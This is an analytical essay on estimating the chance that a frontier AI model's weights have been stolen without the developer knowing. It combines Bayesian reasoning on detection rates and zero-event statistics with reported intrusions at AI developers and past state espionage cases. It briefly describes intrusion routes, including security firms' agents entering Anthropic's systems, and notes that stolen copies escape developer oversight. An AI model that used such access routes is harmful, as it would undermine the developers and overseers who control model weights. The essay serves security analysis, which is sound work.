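# Estimating the probability that a frontier AI model has already been stolen

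## What "already stolen" means and what is publicly known

A frontier AI model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on systems they control and sell access to the models over the internet. Because copying a file leaves the original in place, a spy could steal the weights without the developer noticing.

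That possibility complicates any plan that depends on being ahead. A developer that plans to use a six-month lead for safety testing doesn't have that lead if a rival is already secretly running the same model. So even a developer or government that knows of no theft needs to estimate the probability that one has happened. But two people who give estimates can easily mean different things by "theft".

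### What a thief gains, and what it still needs

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for its study of how to secure model weights. It focused on weights because most of the expense of building a model goes into producing them. It cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. GPT-4 also took thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one specialised chip running for one year) and is rumoured to have used more than ten terabytes of training data. Someone who steals the weights needs none of this money, computing or data. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief probably saves even more, because the training estimates exclude talent and infrastructure.

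The thief still needs two things, the first of which is computing power for inference, which means running a finished model rather than training it. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. About four tokens make three words, so 750 million words would cost less than $5,000. This 2024 estimate is a cost per answer and assumes that the thief already has suitable machines. The number of machines needed depends on the use, from a few for a group that wants help with a single attack to a great many for a state that wants to use the model in all its laboratories.

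A thief also needs the architecture, the structure of the model before training begins. RAND considered it harder to protect than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know, and one of them could leak it from memory. A thief might also infer it from the layout of the weights, though Nevo cautioned that this does not always work completely. Using the weights also takes some skill in machine learning. Nevo regarded all of these requirements as minor compared with the cost of producing the weights.

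Someone who holds a copy also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer can monitor what customers ask its model and close their accounts, but it can't monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. Further training can remove the model's built-in refusals. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that safeguards on models with published weights are effectively meaningless. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights.

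The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make copying them without authorisation easier to spot or block than stealing a design document.

### Which event the number refers to

An undetected theft has happened if a named outside actor holds a usable copy of the weights of a named model by a given date and the developer does not know it. The probability depends on every part of this definition. For example, the claim that one particular intelligence service holds one particular model is much narrower than the claim that somebody holds some frontier model. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five developers had a 5% chance of having had its weights stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft would then be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The chances are probably not independent, because the same few services would attack all five developers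 with the same tools. Thefts would therefore tend to occur together, which makes the chance of at least one lower than 23%.

The date matters because the chance that a model has been stolen starts at zero and grows for as long as the model exists. "Usable" means that the thief can run the copy at or near the original's ability, on hardware it has or can get. "The developer does not know" refers only to the developer. If an intelligence agency has seen the stolen file on a foreign server and told no one, the theft still counts as undetected here.

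A partial copy of a model counts as stolen here only once it is usable. A thief who moves terabytes out slowly to avoid attention may hold a third of the file for weeks. The theft is complete when the thief gets the rest or makes up for the missing part with further training. A full copy that the developer encrypted doesn't count either if the thief lacks the key. An estimate should still take both cases into account, because each makes a completed theft soon afterwards much more likely.

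Stealing an outdated checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at some earlier point in training) counts as stealing that particular model, so an estimate should name the model it covers. When Rodriguez asked Nevo about the lost value of an older copy, Nevo said it depends on what the defender fears. In a contest between countries, the copy's age matters, though the theft might still leave the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the fear is that someone will use a dangerous model to do something terrible, it makes no difference that the developer has a better one a few months later.

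If an employee has copied the weights to a private drive but given them to nobody, no outside actor holds them, so the event has not occurred. But the developer has lost control of the file, and handing it over could take an afternoon. If the employee was working for a foreign service all along, the theft dates from the moment the file leaves the developer's control. Nevo used a calculation to illustrate how exposed developers are to insiders. If 50 employees have full permission to read the weights, and the chief executive is 98% sure that each one is honest, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of a leak. The 98% is not a measurement, and the multiplication assumes that the 50 people are independent. The calculation also concerns who would steal the weights given the opportunity, not who already has. It still shows why a developer would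 want very few people to have that permission.

The definition excludes unauthorised use through an interface. An intruder who gains access to a model this way may do a good deal of harm with its answers, but has no copy to run once the developer cuts off access.

The definition also excludes theft of training methods, although this may reduce a developer's lead by as much as theft of weights. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* recounts that in January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. A rival with such documents must still pay for its own training run, but it can apply the methods to successive models, whereas stolen weights become outdated. Distillation, which means training a model on another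 model's outputs, also copies abilities without taking the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies accused China-based companies of distillation in September 2026.

### Four probabilities

Even after we define the event, "the probability of a theft" can mean at least four things. In an invented example, thieves have taken the weights of 200 out of 1,000 developers in the same position. Of those 200, 100 have noticed, so the detection probability (the chance that a developer would by now have noticed a theft, if one had happened) is one half. Forty of the 100 have told the public.

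| Question | Cases | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Has a theft happened? | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Has a theft happened without the developer noticing? | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Has a theft happened, given that the developer has noticed none? | 100 of 900 | 11% |
| Will the developer announce a theft? | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |

The 11% figure applies to a developer that has looked and found nothing, because it already knows that it is not among the 100 victims who noticed. The gap between 10% and 11% is small, but it widens as theft becomes more common. If there were 800 victims instead of 200, and half of them had noticed, the chance of an unnoticed theft would be 40%, while the chance for a developer that has noticed nothing would be 400 in 600, or 67%.

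An outsider that relies on public announcements, such as a government or a rival company, can rule out only the 40 developers who spoke up. Of the remaining 960, 160 have lost their weights, which is about 17%. The same silence should therefore worry an outsider somewhat more than it worries the developer, because some of the silent developers know their weights were stolen.

Reading a forecast about disclosure as a forecast about theft confuses the first and last rows of the table. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, the market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of ...* runs until the end of 2026. It resolves to yes if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses an attack and believes that the attackers stole the weights of a proprietary model. In May 2026 the price was 41%. That figure is hard to take at face value because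 the market is small, and two traders who explained their bets, both apparently automated, put the chance at 18% and about 25%. One of them pointed out that an attack has to succeed and reach the weights, and that the company then has to admit it against its own interest. If the price were accurate, it would be a lower bound on the probability of theft, since a correct announcement requires a theft. An employee who walked out with the weights on a drive would arguably not count, since the question is about cyberattacks.

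### The public record to November 2026

According to RAND, there has been at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed. Since then, no developer of a closed frontier model has publicly said that anyone stole its weights. The two leaks are a poor guide to how often theft occurs, because those copies circulated openly, while a state that wanted an advantage over its rivals would keep its copy secret.

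The other incidents on record are intrusions that, according to the developers, did not reach the weights. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels (internal chat rooms) open to the whole company. NDTV reports that later that year the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner shared with some board members a memo he had written on the danger of Chinese infiltration. The public did not learn of the intrusion until 2024, so for months outsiders could not have counted an incident that OpenAI knew about.

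In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at cyberattacks for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location with the help of information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the hackers allegedly took about four terabytes from Mercor, which also handles data from model companies. As far as is known, no one copied the model itself.

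It is less clear whether Anthropic said so in those words. The company told reporters that it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, that it had found no evidence of impact on its core systems. The claim that Anthropic explicitly denied a theft of weights comes from an automated trader on Manifold, which quotes no statement by the company. The denial is plausible and would follow from the reported facts, but it should not be treated as a company statement.

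Three more incidents followed between July and October 2026. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI in under 72 hours. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes how they started with a malicious image on the public developer forum and reached the internal code repository, spending less than $3,000 on AI services. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward and says the repository contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models.

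On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The device was there for days before anyone found it, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic account of a Vox report. OpenAI said it had no current indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

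Later that month the start-up Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours, through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents read salary information, meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic said they had not reached source code or model weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reprints a statement in which Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

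The evidence does not support Infobae's conclusion that the protections around the models withstood all three incidents. Hacktron and Cathedral both reported what they found to the companies they had entered, and neither is known to have tried to take the weights. The charge against the engineer concerns recordings of conversations. A patient state intelligence service would go after the weights quite differently, and nobody outside the companies can check their statements about what the intruders failed to reach. The incidents do show that outsiders without state backing could get deep into the internal systems of two leading developers, in Hacktron's case very cheaply.

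In the papers for its stock-market listing in October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* puts the delay at more than a month. Anthropic listed state-sponsored hackers, its own staff and applicants with false identities among the threats, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Neither outlet mentions a theft as the reason for the delay. A company may well delay training because it expects an attack on its next model, even if it has no reason to think its last one was stolen.

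## How much the absence of a known theft proves

If a developer has noticed no theft, that is evidence that none occurred, and the evidence is stronger the better the developer is at detecting thefts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us calculate how much to lower the probability of a theft. The calculation uses the prior, p, which is the probability of a theft before we count this evidence, and the detection probability, d, which is the probability that the developer would have noticed a theft if one had occurred.

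### From silence to a probability

There are two ways for a developer to notice nothing. Either a theft happened and the developer missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or no theft happened, which has probability 1 − p. If we ignore false alarms, these add up to 1 − pd. The probability of theft given that the developer noticed nothing is the first possibility's share of that total:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

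Suppose the prior is 30%. If the developer would notice half of all thefts, the chance of a missed theft is 0.15 and the chance of no theft is 0.70. Dividing 0.15 by 0.85 gives about 18%. Other values of d give very different answers:

| Detection probability d | Chance of a missed theft | Chance of noticing nothing | Probability of theft after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 30% |
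| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 4% |

The absence of a known theft is evidence that none occurred only to the extent that the developer would have detected one. A developer that would catch one theft in ten should barely lower its estimate after a year without a detection, while one that would catch nine in ten can be fairly confident that nothing was stolen that year.

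False alarms make the absence of an alarm slightly less reassuring. Suppose that, when no theft has happened, the developer has a 20% chance of concluding that one has. The chance of no theft and no alarm is then 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so with d = 0.5 the probability of a theft given no alarm rises from 18% to 21%. If the developer were just as likely to raise an alarm without a theft as with one, the probability would stay at 30%.

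Nobody knows d exactly, but for a single possible theft, using its average is enough. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 can enter 0.5 and get 18%.

### What counts as having looked

Looking for evidence and not finding it makes a claim less likely, provided the evidence is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, therefore argued that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually wrong. This argument gives only the direction of the change, and the size depends on d.

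Stephens added two conditions that are important for theft. The first is that someone must have looked. A person who never checks the snow around a cabin for bear tracks learns nothing from not having seen any. The second is that nobody is hiding the evidence. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely whether or not a bear came by. A skilled intruder does the same by deleting the logs that recorded the break-in. Few intruders can hide everything, so d is rarely zero, but it is lower for a careful state service than for a careless criminal. A developer therefore needs a separate d for each kind of thief it worries about, and d is likely to be lowest for the thief with the most to gain.

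The search for Air France Flight 447 shows what happens when searchers overestimate d. The airliner disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009. French investigators sent two ships to listen for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders, but the ships heard nothing in 31 days. The investigators then used sonar to search an area the ships had not covered, without success, and another search failed in 2010.

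The investigators then asked a group of analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the method in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*. The analysts represented the possible locations with 75,000 points, each with a probability. For every failed search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. The calculation for theft is the same, but with two possibilities instead of thousands. A new search in 2011 found the wreck within a week. Stone and colleagues concluded that the beacons had probably failed, so their silence had misled the earlier searchers. A developer makes the same mistake if it treats a lack of alerts as evidence against theft when its monitoring system was switched off or never covered the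 server holding the model's weights.

When the monitoring was put in place also matters. A Reuters story in The Indian Express reports that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto improving its security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. Even if that work improves the alarms on outgoing data, they can't detect a copy taken a year earlier.

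Suppose a developer had a 20% chance of losing its weights last year, when d (the chance of noticing a theft) was 0.1, and has a separate 20% chance this year, after new monitoring raised d to 0.9. If it has noticed nothing, it should put the chance of a theft at 18% for last year and 2% for this year, or about 20% for at least one of the two. Without the new monitoring, the total would have been 33%. Applying the new d to both years would wrongly give a total of 5%.

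New tools can help detect an old theft if the developer kept records from that time for them to search, or if the intruder is still inside. Some thefts also come to light late without new tools, so d for a given theft tends to rise with time.

Running several checks raises d if they don't all fail for the same reason. Two checks that each catch half of all thefts together catch three quarters if their failures are independent, so finding nothing lowers the 30% prior to about 10%. If both checks rely on the same logs, an intruder who alters the logs defeats both, and the probability of theft stays at 18%.

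Most public information about the developers' security concerns how easy it is to get in, which affects p more than d. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. OpenAI says it now reviews them regularly and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories. None of this gives a figure for d. Anthropic's statement that its monitoring flagged part of Cathedral's intrusion is one of the few public clues about d, but it concerns business systems rather than the servers that hold weights.

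A developer can partly measure d by having a trusted team try to copy a dummy weights file without warning the staff who watch for intruders. If the staff notice seven attempts out of ten, 0.7 is a reasonable starting value for attackers as skilled as the team, though too high for a better-equipped state.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that missing evidence counts only when finding it was highly likely. Geologists who study the distant past often rely on missing evidence even though they had little chance of finding any. Brewer thinks they are right to do so, because it leads them to investigate related hypotheses. A year without a known theft is likewise a good reason to investigate whether an AI developer's alarms would have worked, but it doesn't lower the probability of theft by more than the formula allows.

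### What 15 quiet lab-years can rule out

The formula needs a prior. One way to get it is to estimate how high the theft rate could still be if no developer in a group has noticed a theft over several years. The theft rate, μ, is the expected number of successful thefts per year against one developer. A lab-year is one developer watched for one year, so watching five developers for three years gives 15 lab-years.

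Medical researchers face the same problem when a new treatment has harmed nobody so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons to use the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. For 15 lab-years without a theft, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/15, or 0.2 thefts per lab-year.

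The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no thefts in n lab-years, which is e^(−μn) if thefts happen independently at rate μ. When μn equals 3, that chance is about 5%. So if the true rate were 0.2 per lab-year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no thefts in 15 lab-years, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general formula for the upper bound on the rate as −log(α)/n, where α is the accepted chance of error. For 15 lab-years, the bound is 0.2 at 95% confidence and 0.11 at 80%.

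Eypasch and colleagues gave the rule only for n above 30, but 3/n still works for 15 lab-years as an upper limit on a rate. The restriction applies to the probability of an event in a single trial, which 3/n only approximates. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit on that probability as 1 − α^(1/n), which is 18% for 15 trials. A rate of 3/15, or 0.2 thefts a year, corresponds to the same 18% chance of at least one theft in a year, because some years would have more than one.

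Imperfect detection matters far more. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients and the length of follow-up. If developers notice a fraction d of thefts, they observe thefts at rate μd, and 3/n is a bound on μd. The bound on μ, the rate of all thefts, is therefore 3/(nd).

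| Share of thefts that developers notice | Upper bound on thefts a year | Chance of at least one theft in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 18% |
| Half | 0.4 | 33% |
| A quarter | 0.8 | 55% |
| A tenth | 2.0 | 86% |

If developers would notice only a quarter of thefts, 15 lab-years without a known theft provide only as much evidence as 3.75 lab-years in which they would notice every theft. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary. If 99% of a town's people report no burglaries, burglary there is at least rare, but the same report from only 10% of them is much weaker evidence. With a quarter of thefts noticed, the 15 lab-years don't even rule out that the average developer is more likely than not to have its weights stolen in any given year.

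Outsiders are in an even weaker position, because they see only the thefts that developers announce. In the invented example of 1,000 developers, outsiders knew of only one theft in five. With 15 lab-years and no announcements, their upper bound would be one theft a year. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs.

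Counting 15 lab-years also assumes that the years are independent and alike. They probably aren't, because the same few intelligence services attack every developer, and a year in which states had little interest in AI models is weak evidence about the present. If the 15 lab-years provide only as much information as five independent ones, every bound in the table triples.

Uncertainty about d matters more here than it did for a single theft. Suppose that all the developers have the same d, and that it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Using the average of 0.5 would give a bound of 0.4 thefts a year. But if d is 0.1, it is 0.1 for every developer, and most thefts in all 15 lab-years would have stayed unknown. Allowing for that possibility raises the bound to about 1.5.

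### How much the choice of prior matters

The rule of three gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with the record, which is a poor guess at the actual rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, point out that decision makers also need an estimate of the most likely risk, and that combining several worst cases makes the result more pessimistic than intended. They suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate after zero events. For 15 lab-years, that is 0.027 thefts per lab-year, compared with the rule-of-three bound of 0.2.

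A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior for the theft rate and updates it on the years without a known theft. People who want a prior that assumes as little as possible often choose the Jeffreys prior, which for a rate has the same effect as having seen half a theft before the record starts. After 15 lab-years without a known theft, the average estimate is 0.5/15, or 0.033 thefts a year. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely at the start, also sounds neutral, but it has the effect of one earlier theft and doubles the estimate to 1/15, or 0.067.

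| Method | If developers notice every theft | If they notice a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of Quigley and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| Jeffreys prior, average | 0.033 | 0.13 |
| Flat prior, average | 0.067 | 0.27 |
| Jeffreys prior, 95% upper limit | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Flat prior, 95% upper limit | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rule of three | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The choice of prior matters a lot with 15 quiet lab-years, but with a few hundred, all of these numbers would be so small that it would hardly matter. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared supposedly neutral priors for the probability of an event that had never occurred. Depending on the prior, the 95% upper limit ranged from almost zero to 1.8% after 167 trials, and from almost zero to 24% after ten. They concluded that such priors are not really neutral when the data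 contain no events, and that analysts should use a prior based on what they know.

Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before an X-ray. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's. Winkler and colleagues instead started by assuming that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, and got a best estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%. For weights theft, the equivalent of the old agent's record is the record of what states have stolen from other well-defended organisations.

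Winkler and colleagues also warned that a deliberately cautious input can produce a reckless conclusion. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had correctly given about 13,000 negative results. The best estimate of the false-positive rate put the chance that she was ill at 5.3%. Using the rule of three as a cautious figure for false positives would have lowered it to 1.8%, making the illness look less likely than it was. Someone planning around a possible theft could make a similar mistake by entering 0.8 thefts a year to be safe, concluding that the lead has already gone, and cutting safety testing short. It is better to estimate each input as accurately as possible and add any margin of safety when making the decision.

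### Is a number without data false precision?

Many people will object to putting a percentage on an event that has never been observed. The "18%" above is the result of putting two guesses into a formula, not a measurement. The method is also a choice. Stratigery's *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened* summarises a 2011 article by Raymond Freeman, who found 13 ways to assign a frequency to a disaster that has not happened yet.

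The objection to decimals and single-number estimates is right. If someone thinks that p is between 0.1 and 0.5 and d is between 0.1 and 0.7, the formula gives anything from 3% to 47%, so the honest answer is that range, along with the assumptions behind it.

A developer that declines to estimate the probability of theft still has to decide how much to rely on its lead. Counting on the full lead treats the probability as zero, and writing off the lead treats it as 100%. Both are more extreme than any estimate in the range of 3% to 47%, and neither comes with assumptions that a critic could check. Putting numbers on the inputs also shows where more work would help. Starting from p = 0.30 and d = 0.5, increasing p to 0.5 raises the estimate from 18% to 33%, while increasing d to 0.9 lowers it to 4%.

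The Air France search is some evidence that rough numbers can be useful for a one-off event. Stone and colleagues weighted three accounts of the crash at 35%, 35% and 30% after talking to the investigators. No one could have measured those weights through repeated trials, but the resulting map led searchers to the wreck. The comparison with model theft is limited, because the analysts knew that there was a wreck and that it lay within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position. They also had data from nine earlier accidents. Finding the wreck showed how good their map was, whereas someone who estimates the chance of an undetected theft may never find out how good the estimate was.

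### Does a worried prior only return the worry?

People who spend their time thinking about weights theft worry about it more than most people do. If they choose a prior of 30% and assume that developers would notice a tenth of thefts, the formula gives 28%. A critic could fairly say that this result only reflects how worried they already were.

The critic is right when d is low, but the same objection applies to a low prior. Someone who starts at 3% with the same d ends at 2.7%, and has no more evidence for being calm than the other person has for being worried, because the absence of a known theft is weak evidence if nobody has looked properly.

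When developers are better at detecting theft, a period without a known theft brings analysts' estimates closer together. Suppose a worried analyst expects 0.5 thefts per lab-year, about as firmly as if they had seen one theft in two lab-years. A calm analyst expects 0.02, as if they had seen one theft in 50 lab-years. Their estimates start a factor of 25 apart. After 15 lab-years without a known theft, the estimates fall to 0.059 and 0.015, a factor of four apart, if developers would have noticed every theft. If developers would have noticed only a quarter of thefts, the estimates fall to 0.17 and 0.019, a factor of nine apart.

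Both analysts have good reason to support better monitoring. They can also state in advance what would change their minds. If several years of monitoring caught most test attacks without finding a theft, and the worried analyst still would not lower the estimate, the critic's complaint would be justified. In the meantime, both should base their priors as much as they can on cases that neither chose to suit their own views. The most relevant are past attempts by states to break into organisations that were trying hard to keep them out.

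## How often states have broken into well-defended targets

Official investigators have reconstructed several thefts in which a state got into an organisation that had strong reasons to keep it out. Their accounts describe how such thefts happen and how victims discover them. It is much harder to estimate a theft rate for AI developers from these accounts, because nobody has a list of failed attempts or undetected thefts.

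### Six known thefts

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from 1944 and gave a Soviet courier details of the plutonium bomb. US codebreakers uncovered him in 1949 by decrypting old Soviet telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb of much the same design.

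More recent spies have mostly broken in through computer networks. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held the background checks that the government runs on people who need access to secrets. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion to July 2012. In March 2014 a third party told OPM about a breach. OPM watched the intruder for about two months, during which the intruder copied documents describing the systems that held the background checks. OPM expelled the intruder on 27 May, unaware that an attacker had used a contractor's login to gain another foothold 20 days earlier. Attackers took the background checks in July and August, personnel records in December, and fingerprints in March 2015.

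OPM found the larger theft only in April 2015, after a contractor on its security team reported suspicious network traffic. The stolen background checks covered more than 20 million people. In July 2014, the month that theft began, OPM had told the press that the earlier intruder took no personal information. A developer that has expelled one intruder and announced that nothing important is missing could also have an undetected theft in progress.

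Congressional investigators concluded that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) logged too little for anyone to know everything the attackers took, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). US officials suspected China, and the investigators thought the likely culprit was Deep Panda, a group that others have linked to the Chinese military, according to the Associated Press' *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (2016).

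A theft from Microsoft may be the best comparison with stolen weights, because the thief took a single secret file without the company noticing. The file was a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to confirm users' identities, so anyone with a copy can forge passes that those systems accept. In May 2023 a group known as Storm-0558 used a key from 2016 to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, tied the group to the Chinese state. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

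The State Department noticed first, on 15 June, and an alert that its staff had written helped to confirm the intrusion. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft did not work out until 26 June that the intruders were forging passes with the 2016 key. It then investigated 46 hypotheses about how they had got it, including that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it. Nine months later, it still didn't know how or when the key was stolen. In September 2023 it had told the public that the key probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when the machine fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence for this, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024.

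Nobody detected the theft of Microsoft's key. The State Department detected the intrusion only when the intruders used the key to open mailboxes that the department was monitoring. A state that ran stolen weights on its own machines would leave no trace in any customer's logs. Developers do have one advantage over Microsoft, because weights fill terabytes and are harder to steal unnoticed than a tiny key.

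Google's analysts connected Storm-0558 to the group behind two older thefts. In 2009, in Operation Aurora, that group took trade secrets from Google and more than two dozen other companies. In 2011 it broke into the security firm RSA and stole the secret keys behind SecurID, a system that produced login codes for tens of millions of people. Storm-0558 was also inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought in 2020. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had compromised the computer before the purchase, after which Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login. Microsoft thinks this intrusion probably led to the theft of the signing key, but it has produced no specific evidence of that.

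F5 makes equipment and software that many large organisations use to manage their network traffic. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) reports that on 9 August 2025 F5 detected a state-backed intruder who had already had long-term access. The intruder stole part of the source code of BIG-IP, F5's main product, and information about security flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the intrusion has since been attributed to a China-based espionage group. The US cyber agency CISA warned that the stolen material would help the thief attack F5's customers, according to The Hacker News (2025).

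F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October, after a delay requested by the US Justice Department, according to RH-ISAC's *F5 States Threat Actors Accessed Undisclosed BIG-IP Flaws and Source Code*. For more than nine weeks before that, an outsider would have counted F5 among the companies with no known theft.

| Target | Suspected state | Way in | What the thief took | Entry | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
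| Manhattan Project | Soviet Union | Staff who spied | Bomb design | By 1944 | 1949, by US codebreakers (Fuchs) |
| Google and others (Aurora) | China | Company networks | Trade secrets | 2009 | Google announced it in January 2010 |
| RSA | China | Company network | Keys behind login codes | 2011 | RSA announced it in 2011 |
| OPM | China | Contractor's login | Background checks, personnel records, fingerprints | First known access July 2012 | April 2015, by a contractor on its security team |
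| Microsoft | China | Unknown | Signing key | Unknown | June 2023, by the State Department |
| F5 | China | Long-term access to development systems | Source code, details of unpatched flaws | Well before discovery | August 2025, by F5 |

The six cases are less independent than they look. In five of them the evidence points to China, and in three of those five it points to what may be a single group. A developer worried about a different state, or about criminals, can learn less from them.

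### Were the targets really well defended?

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed it. It changed keys of this type by hand until 2021, when it stopped changing them because the process had caused a major outage. No automatic system alerted the responsible staff to the keys' age. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The congressional investigators likewise called the OPM breaches avoidable.

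A careful AI developer has less to fear from states than a careless organisation does, so the experience of OPM does not apply directly to a developer that has encrypted its weights and monitors every connection to the servers that hold them. But Microsoft has been defending itself against states for far longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has, and it still overlooked a key that was years out of date. Young companies that are growing quickly probably overlook things too.

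Hindsight also makes victims look more careless than their peers. An investigator who starts from a successful attack will nearly always find a mistake that allowed it. Nobody writes a detailed report about an organisation that made the same mistake and escaped attack, so we can't tell whether the victims were worse defended than similar organisations or just more interesting to the attacker.

### Why the cases give no success rate

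The success rate of state espionage can't be calculated because neither the number of successes nor the number of attempts is known. Failed attempts rarely become public, since the defender may not notice them and has little reason to announce them. Some successes also stay hidden because the victim never finds out or keeps quiet. Of the more than two dozen companies that Operation Aurora hit, only Google both confirmed that it was a victim and publicly blamed China.

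Suppose, for example, that the public knows of ten successful thefts from a certain kind of target. These invented numbers show two situations that would look the same from outside:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 50 |
| Failed attempts | 90 | 10 |
| Successful thefts | 10 | 40 |
| Thefts that became public | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 10% | 80% |

Most attempts fail in situation A and every theft comes to light, while in situation B most attempts succeed and only a quarter of the thefts come to light. Adding another ten famous cases would not help tell the situations apart, because it would double the fourth row in both and leave the other rows unknown.

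The selection of cases makes the problem worse, because investigators, journalists and reference works all choose cases in which something important was stolen. Anyone who reads only about OPM, Microsoft and F5 will conclude that states nearly always succeed, and they can't check that against the total number of attempts, which isn't published.

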